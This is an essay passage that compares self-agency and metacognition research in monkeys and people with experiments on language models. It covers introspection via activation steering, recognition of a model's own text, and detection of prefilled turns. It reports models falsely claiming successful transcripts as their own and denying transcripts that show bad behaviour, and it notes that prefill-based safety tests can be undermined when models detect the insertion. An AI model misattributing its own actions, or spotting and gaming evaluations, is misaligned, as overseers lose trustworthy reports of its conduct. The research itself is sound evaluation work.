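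### Do monkeys monitor their own minds?

Because rhesus monkeys succeed in tests of metacognition and also show self-agency, Couchman concludes that they have a kind of self-awareness very similar to ours.

The usual experiment lets a monkey decline a memory test. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of information seeking in an Arctic fox, summarises two versions. Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and later asked them to find it, sometimes letting them skip the question for a less preferred food. They skipped more questions after long delays and stayed accurate on the ones they answered. Kornell, Son and Terrace instead let monkeys bet on their answers. A monkey saw six pictures, had to find one of them among nine, and then chose between a high-confidence icon that gave a large reward or nothing and a low-confidence icon that always gave a small reward. It chose the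 high-confidence icon more often after correct answers.

*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* tested monkeys on the order of two pictures from a list. The monkeys declined tests more often when the pictures had been close together in the list, and they also found these tests hardest. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

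Researchers disagree about what such a monkey must be monitoring. In *Meta-cognition in Animals: A Skeptical Look* (2008), Peter Carruthers argues that a weak belief can produce the same behaviour as a thought about that belief. A monkey with a faint memory would be only weakly drawn to any answer, so it would choose the small, certain reward.

To raise its accuracy by skipping questions, a monkey needs a signal for whether a memory is there, but it doesn't need to represent the memory as belonging to itself. Suppose it remembers the picture on 60 percent of trials and otherwise guesses among four options. If it must answer every question, it is right 60 + 10 = 70 percent of the time. If it skips half the trials on which it has forgotten, it answers 80 percent of the questions and gets (60 + 5) / 80 = 81 percent of those right.

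Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, separates public cues, which an observer could also detect, from private ones. The length of a delay is public, so a monkey might decline tests after long waits without consulting its memory. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys also tended to decline when they had been given no picture to remember, but a missing picture is a public cue too. The order experiment gives stronger evidence, because better accuracy on chosen tests suggests the monkeys were using something that varied with their knowledge. Couchman mentions a more striking case, in which researchers disrupted monkeys' memories with magnetic pulses and the monkeys could tell when this had happened.

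Private monitoring therefore has reasonable support, and some of the evidence points to a central process shared across tasks. Hampton reports that a competing task harms a monkey's judgement of what it knows more than it harms the answer itself. Monkeys that learn to monitor themselves in one kind of task can also do so in others, "at least weakly", which is more transfer than any cursor study has shown.

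But the species that can recognise their own actions don't always seem to be the ones that can monitor their own memory. Killeen's pigeons could report whether they had caused a light to go off, while Hampton describes the evidence for metacognition in pigeons as relatively weak. Capuchins are more consistent with a shared ability, because they do poorly at metacognition and those that Jorgensen and colleagues tested also did poorly in the race against the computer. Neither comparison is strong, because the tests differed and Hampton warns that some apparent differences between species may reflect how researchers designed the tasks.

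Even people may judge which action was their own without monitoring their own minds. Constant, Salomon and Filevich (2021) reach this conclusion about the effect of noise on agency judgements in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*. If the same is true of monkeys, the cursor test and the opt-out test measure different things, and passing both doesn't show that a monkey uses one model of the self for both.

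A direct test would add the opt-out response to the cursor task. Monkeys that had learned to skip memory questions would see two cursors and could choose one or skip. If they skipped more often when the distractor closely matched their own cursor, and did so from the first trials, before they could learn what skipping earned in this task, the same monitoring would cover both memory and agency. Nobody appears to have published this experiment.

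### Separate signals in people

The cursor tests concern effects outside the body, while the comparator began as an explanation of how people sense their own bodily movements. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether people judge their control over their movements and over outside effects in the same way. Forty volunteers played a virtual game in which they swung a ball around a pole to hit a target, using a lever hidden from view. On each trial they threw twice. The screen showed one throw accurately, and in the other the computer altered either the lever's movement on the screen or the ball's flight. The volunteers chose the throw they felt they had controlled more and rated their confidence in that choice.

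After allowing for how hard the choices were, people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well for movement and ball. But people whose confidence was a good guide for one did not reliably have confidence that was a good guide for the other. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp also differed between the two conditions. Charalampaki and colleagues suggest that movement and outcome may contribute to the sense of agency through distinct processes.

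The missing correlation is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated. With 40 people, a correlation below about 0.31 would not reach the usual threshold for significance. Measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy are also noisy. If each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, and the study would probably miss it. Both the correlation and the brain-recording results came from exploratory analyses.

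Earlier experiments, reviewed by Charalampaki and colleagues, don't settle the matter. People's sense of control depended more on the outcome in some and more on the movement in others. In one experiment of the second kind, people steered a cursor towards falling targets. When the experimenters added turbulence to the cursor or credited people with hits they hadn't made, people's ratings of control depended more on how well the cursor followed their hand than on the number of hits. The robot-hand experiment by Caspar and colleagues suggests that information about the body and the outcome is combined at some point.

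Few people doubt that humans have some kind of integrated self-model, since a person can say which throw was hers, remember it a week later and explain why it missed. If people still process movements and their outcomes partly separately, separate processes in a chimpanzee are weak evidence that she lacks such a model. The results of those processes could be integrated later, when they are used to guide a decision.

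Monkeys could do a version of this experiment. An experimenter could alter either a video image of the monkey's arm or the cursor that the arm controls. The monkey would then indicate during which of two movements it had been in control, and touch the place where its hand had stopped. If altering only the cursor also shifted where the monkey touched, a mistake about an outside effect would have led to a mistake about its own body.

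## Can AI systems tell their own actions from others'?

Some AI systems can tell their own actions from others' in narrow tests. The best evidence comes from language models, which can sometimes tell whether they meant to say a word that appears in their own turn, apparently by checking it against what they were about to say. But an AI agent usually works from a transcript that labels who did what, so it can give the right answer by reading the labels, which monkeys in joystick experiments can't do.

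### Finding oneself in a video game

*Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the cursor test. To play several simple video games well, players had to find which of a number of figures they controlled. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn a game by trial and error, were far from optimal, although they excel at much more complex games.

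De Freitas and colleagues start from a minimal notion of the self as a representation of one's body in a particular place and time, with a tag that marks this body as the one taking the actions. A program can learn many ordinary games without such a tag. If the player is always the spaceship at the bottom of the screen, the program only has to learn which moves earn rewards when the spaceship is in a given position. This isn't enough when the program could be controlling any of several figures.

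The comparison favoured the people, who brought years of experience with games and pointers. Algorithms of this kind normally start with none.

Earlier programs had solved parts of the problem by looking for contingency, meaning events that depend on one's own actions. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, had a program learn which regions of an Atari screen its actions affected. Gold and Scassellati (2009), in *Using Probabilistic Reasoning over Time to Self-Recognize*, programmed a robot to learn how its motor commands related to the movement its camera picked up. The robot then classified moving things as itself, another agent or an inanimate object. The Kyoto chimpanzees always had one cursor of their own to choose, so the task gave them no way to answer "another agent" or "an inanimate object".

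The algorithms of 2023 are a poor guide to current agents, which start a new game with a lot of general knowledge. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested agents on fast-moving minigames. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a script that tracked a marker on each of several turning gears, estimated its speed from recent screenshots and released a clutch when the marker was due to reach its target. In another, its script tracked a ball on a tilting board and steered it along waypoints, but the attempt failed. The games are hard for people too, and one of the researchers solved nine of the 20 he or she played for the first time at the same difficulty.

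Neither of these games requires the agent to discover which thing it controls, although both involve predicting how things on a screen will move, which is part of a self-finding game. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of De Freitas and colleagues' games with agents like Astra. Such an agent could probably succeed by writing a script that jiggles the controls and picks the figure that jiggles too. That would show that it knows a method for finding out what it controls, which is different from noticing this as it acts.

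### Did the model mean to say that?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. In a chat, the text consists of turns by a user and an assistant, the character whose words the model writes. Some software lets other people write part of the assistant's turn as though the model had written it. This text is called a prefill.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested whether versions of the company's model Claude refer back to what they were about to say. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled its response with a random word such as "bread" instead of letting it answer. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

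Lindsey then took the pattern of the model's internal activity that goes with "bread", which he had recorded earlier, and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model now called the word intentional more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. He also tried adding the pattern for "bread" after the prefill, during the follow-up question. This did not have the same effect, so the pattern had to be present before the word appeared. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the added pattern had overwritten it.

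In this experiment, the model's behavior resembles a comparator because its answer depends on both what it had prepared to say and what appeared in its turn. These correspond to the predicted step p and the seen step s in the cursor formula. Kaneko and Tomonaga could only change s, by delaying or rotating the cursor. Lindsey kept s the same and moved p towards it, and the mismatch seemed to go away. Nobody has done this to a chimpanzee. The nearest equivalent in monkeys is Sommer and Wurtz's silencing of the copied eye-movement command, which removed some of p instead of replacing it.

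The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested. Many others showed a smaller effect, but some of these could be luck, because Lindsey compared the models using each one's best result across different layers and intervention strengths. Suppose a model disowned the prefill in 80 percent of 50 trials, and the intervention did nothing. The difference between two such measurements would have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the best of 20 independent settings would show a drop of about 15 points by chance. The effect in Opus 4.1 is less likely to be luck, because it appeared in a particular range of layers and only when the intervention came before the prefill.

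A more serious difficulty is that the model might not be retrieving a stored intention. Lindsey points out that it could instead work out from the sentence what it would have produced, or do something between this and looking up an earlier plan. Adding "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence could make "bread" seem a natural response to that sentence, whoever gave it. An experimenter could check by attributing the prefilled word to another speaker and asking the model whether that speaker meant it. If the intervention changed this answer as much as it changed the model's answer about its own word, the model would be judging how well a word fits a sentence rather than whether the word was its own.

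Lindsey also tested whether models detect an added pattern when asked directly about "injected thoughts". Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the pattern and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, with no false alarms on trials without a pattern. Adding the pattern worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network, compared with slightly over halfway in the prefill test. Lindsey concludes that the two tests involve different mechanisms.

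Researchers have found the same ability in models whose internal workings can be inspected. Uzay Macar, summarising work with Li Yang, reports modest detection rates with no false positives. The ability was absent in base models, which are trained only to predict text, and emerged during post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models could detect that something was wrong but not reliably identify it, and tended to name common, concrete things instead.

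Such an alarm would resemble the single "no match" mark that could explain Hoffman's monkey results. It can't fully explain the prefill result, because the effect depended on the added pattern matching the prefilled word, and an alarm alone carries no information about which word the model had prepared.

### Two ways of registering a mismatch

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for the comparison inside Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's open model. They wrote eight pairs of questions, one vague and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". On the vague questions, the model tended to choose the same topic, while its base version's choices varied much more. The researchers could therefore start its answer with "Haggis is", a reasonable reply that the model probably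 would not have chosen, and ask whether someone had prefilled the beginning.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them later. G. and Lindsey replaced the results stored for the vague question with those for the specific one. When the model's answer began with a prefill about haggis, this made the stored question match the answer. In the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model's probability for the verdict "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, it was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

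The reverse also worked. When the model had chosen its own food and the researchers swapped in the results for the haggis question, the model wrongly reported a prefill. They could cause this error in all eight topics, at least when they made the swap at the right moment.

G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between a stored intention and the answer. But the swap changes the question as well as the intention. A model that reads "Describe haggis" followed by an essay on pizza could infer interference from the mismatch, whatever it had planned to say. This simpler explanation doesn't account for the original detections, because haggis is a fair answer to a request for any food. To flag it, the model must compare haggis with what it would have chosen, either from memory or by working it out again. A cleaner swap would use two vague questions that lead the model to different foods but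 don't demand haggis, so that only the model's own choice would change.

The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison when asked. A chimpanzee's comparator has to run during the movement, which then disappears, but a language model can make the comparison later because the whole exchange stays available to it.

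The same study found another kind of mismatch signal that operates while the model reads. It concerns the surprise of a word, S, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that word. A word expected with probability 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one expected with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. The average surprise the model should expect from its own choices is the entropy of its prediction, H, which measures how uncertain it is about the next word. G. and Lindsey found that uncertainty after the word changed roughly in line with

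ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

where ΔH is the change in entropy from one word to the next. When a word is more surprising than expected, the model becomes less certain about what follows. This is a comparator written in probabilities, since S is large when the word that arrives differs from the prediction. The researchers also found internal activity that tracks surprise, and strengthening it raised the model's uncertainty.

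This mechanism gives a model a faint way of recognising its own writing. Five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models tested, with about 2 billion parameters, and grew with size. But the signal depends on how predictable the text is, not on who wrote it. An answer a model wrote yesterday has the same expected surprise as one it is writing now to the same question, because both come from the same probabilities, so a model could not use this measure alone to distinguish a live action from a replayed one.

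The surprise signal did not affect the verdicts about prefills. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into the part that used the model's representations of surprise and uncertainty and the part that did not, and only the second part changed the verdict. Llama therefore resembles Kaneko and Tomonaga's chimpanzees in one way, since it uses different information to adjust its behaviour from moment to moment than to answer a question about itself.

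### Does a model know its own writing?

Many more studies test whether models recognise finished text they wrote on another occasion, with conflicting results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that several models recognised their own summaries without special training, and that an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant recognised its own text across a range of tasks, while its base version did poorly. Researchers also found a direction in the Llama assistant's internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make it claim or deny having written a text.

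*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports the opposite. When asked whether they had written a given text, most of the models tested scored below 90 percent, the score a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten was its own. When asked which of ten models had written the text, they did little better than chance.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement over whether models can recognize their own text to how researchers asked the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and computer code. Models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one alone, just as an animal might do better when choosing between two cursors than when judging one. Accuracy also varied with the kind of text.

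Models tend to claim good writing as their own, which is the main reason for caution. St. Amand and colleagues asked the same models which of two texts was better, and these judgments correlated closely with the models' judgments of authorship, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the kind of text. Models recognised their own work almost perfectly against weaker models and scored below chance against stronger ones. The outcome similarly affected the judgments of Schreiner and colleagues' volunteers, who felt more responsible for a green target than a red one, whether or not they had hit it.

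Text quality doesn't seem to fully explain how models recognize their own writing. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy against an equally strong rival, 21 of 23 models were above 50 percent in the two-text test, 17 of them by a statistically reliable margin. But when single texts were placed in the assistant's turn, every estimate was within 5 percentage points of chance. Training a model on one form of the test generally raised its accuracy on others and made it more likely to prefer its own text when asked about quality.

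Even perfect scores on text-recognition tests would be weak evidence of a sense of agency. Someone can recognise her handwriting on an old shopping list by its style, but this doesn't show whether she can tell that she is writing now. Cursor experiments that replay the animal's own earlier movements remove the style cue, whereas most text-recognition tests compare the model's style with somebody else's.

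### Prefilled turns in longer conversations

Tests with prefills come closer, because the model has to judge a turn in the current conversation. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters, and for each model kept those it answered consistently across seven wordings. They inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from a prefill.

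Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched conversation. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of trial was 55 to 68 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Under the most explicit questioning, it detected 95 percent of the insertions in its reasoning, but Wang and colleagues found that warning models about prefills beforehand also produced more false alarms.

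Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything odd. Opus 4.5 did so for about a quarter of the insertions into its reasoning. Across models, how often a model returned to its usual answer was almost unrelated to how well it could report a prefill (r = 0.08). A model can return to its preference without sensing that anyone interfered, so this result doesn't necessarily show another separation between correcting an action and judging whose it was. The two behaviours also depended on different cues. Claude models were more likely to flag inserted reasoning when another model had reworded it, while whether the text opposed the model's preference mainly affected whether the model abandoned the text's position.

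In more realistic settings, superficial cues strongly influenced the models' answers. Opus 4.5 said that 88 percent of prefilled transcripts showing bad behaviour were not its own, but it may deny any bad behaviour, since there were no comparable transcripts of its own for comparison. In transcripts of programming tasks, Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all of the transcripts, including most of its own successes. One set of transcripts contained hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them substantially changed the results.

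Wang and colleagues then controlled for such differences by showing 14 models the same conversations, with some of the assistant's turns replaced. The best model, Opus 4.6, rated a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. But when the models were asked only to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they rarely did. Most of this ability therefore appears only when the models are asked about it. Similarly, Hoffman's monkeys may have kept track of their own role mainly because they were likely to be tested on it.

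Whether a model can tell its own actions from others' matters for safety testing. Many tests insert a passage of misbehaviour into a model's turn and check whether the model continues it. If the model recognises that it didn't write the passage, its good behaviour afterwards may not show whether it would continue misbehaviour it had started itself.

### Reading the label

The larger problem with applying these results to AI agents is that a transcript normally identifies the author of every turn. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and an agent's commands are kept separate from the software's output. An agent asked who deleted a file can find the deletion and check whose turn it is in, but a monkey has no such label to show which cursor it controls.

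Prefills are useful for research because they place text the model did not write in its turn, which makes the turn's label false. On the standard question, Opus 4.5 accepted the false label on 65 to 91 percent of the insertions that opposed its preferences. A model that relies on the label is usually right, because in ordinary use most of the text in its turn is its own. A safety researcher who asks a model "did you do that?" therefore learns mainly that the model can read the label.

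G. and Lindsey separated the effect of the label from that of the text by showing Llama its own answers and those of four other models, each placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any turns. The model's own text lowered its uncertainty wherever it appeared, and the assistant's label lowered it further. In their formula, the sensitivity to surprise, a, was similar with and without the chat format, but β was strongly negative in the chat format and near zero elsewhere. This means that with the label present, the model became more certain even when a word was exactly as surprising as expected.

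During training, a model seems to learn first to use the assistant label to tell its own text from others'. G. and Lindsey followed another model, OLMo-3, through post-training. After training on example answers, it was less uncertain about its own text than about other models' text, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers then extended this difference to text without the assistant label.

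Language models also face a limit that training could not remove. A model's internal activity depends on the text it has processed, so a word produces the same activity whether the model wrote it or someone else inserted it. The model can detect an inserted word only if the word differs from what it was likely to write. A monkey's brain, by contrast, sends a motor command when the monkey moves its arm but not when someone else moves it, even if the two movements are identical. For a model, a perfect copy of its own action is an extreme version of Daprati and colleagues' hardest trials, because there is no difference to detect.

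### A replay test for AI agents

The replayed-cursor experiment tested whether chimpanzees could tell a cursor that responded to their current actions from a recording of their earlier ones. The same design would suit an AI agent that receives images of a screen and sends commands. At each step, the agent would choose up, down, left, right or stay. The screen would show two identical grey squares, one following the commands and the other replaying a path the agent had steered on an earlier run. The images would contain no names, colours or status messages that revealed which square was which. After ten steps, the experimenter would ask which square the agent was controlling, with "neither" as a possible answer.

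The replay could be too similar to the agent's current moves. Post-trained models are often very predictable, so an agent might take nearly the same route every time it saw the same target. Suppose it makes its favourite move with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. If the replay comes from an identical situation, the two squares move alike on about 81 percent of steps, and stay together for all ten steps on one run in eight. Even a perfect observer would then score only 94 percent. If the agent made its favourite move 99 percent of the time, the best possible score would be 59 percent. The target would therefore have to change at random between runs, as it should have done for the chimpanzees. The current and replayed targets should also sometimes coincide, so that the agent can't identify its own square just by seeing which one heads for the target.

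Even with the labels removed from the screen, the agent's commands remain in its transcript, and it could try to identify its square by comparing them with the pictures. To test how well this works, the experimenter could show a fresh copy of the model the same commands and pictures, presented as another player's game, and ask which square that player controlled. If the copy did as well as the agent, the task would require only reading a record, and having taken the actions would give the agent no advantage.

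Prefills would supply the passive-movement condition missing from the cursor studies. On some runs, the software would write random commands in the agent's turn, and one square would follow them. An agent that matches the pictures to the transcript would say it controlled that square, while one that compares each command with what it was about to do should answer "neither".

An agent could pass these checks with only a comparator, so the next test would require it to use the comparator's result for something else. Before the game starts, the experimenter could explain that a player whose square knocks down a wall must rebuild it, and that rebuilding a wall someone else knocked down wastes points. When a square knocks down a wall during the run, the experimenter would watch whether the agent rebuilds it, without asking which square the agent controls.

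If the agent answers the question about the squares in writing, it could use that answer as a label when deciding about the wall. With software, unlike with a chimpanzee, the experimenter can easily avoid this by saving the run at the moment the wall falls and continuing it twice, once with the question and once with the game, so that neither answer appears in the other's transcript.

The table sets out what each kind of system should do. The last three rows adapt tests of integration proposed earlier for primates.

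| Test | Narrow comparator | Integrated self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the live square over the replay | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Decide whether to rebuild the wall, without being asked about the squares | Decision unrelated to whose square hit it | Rebuilds when its own square hit it |
| Control a musical tone instead of a square | No better than a fresh copy | Better than a fresh copy from the first runs |
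| Be tricked into choosing the replay | Only the choice of square is wrong | Also wrong about its position and the wall |

The second row is weaker evidence when the subject is an AI agent than when it is a chimpanzee. A language model is good at combining facts, so it could reason that the left square obeyed its commands and hit the wall, and that it must therefore rebuild. This would go beyond a narrow comparator, but the agent might be working out which square was its own from scratch each time it needed to know.

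The manipulation in the last row would help separate these cases. The experimenter could delay the live square and choose a replay that follows the agent's commands for the first few steps. As in the version proposed for chimpanzees, an agent that relies on one stored belief about which square it controls should usually get the square and the wall wrong on the same trials. An agent that works out the two answers separately should get both wrong on the same trial only by chance.

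Differences in difficulty between runs would also make the mistakes coincide. To allow for this, the experimenter could continue each saved run a hundred times with each question. An agent that had already settled on the wrong square would give the same wrong answer almost every time, while one working out its answer afresh in a difficult case would be less consistent.
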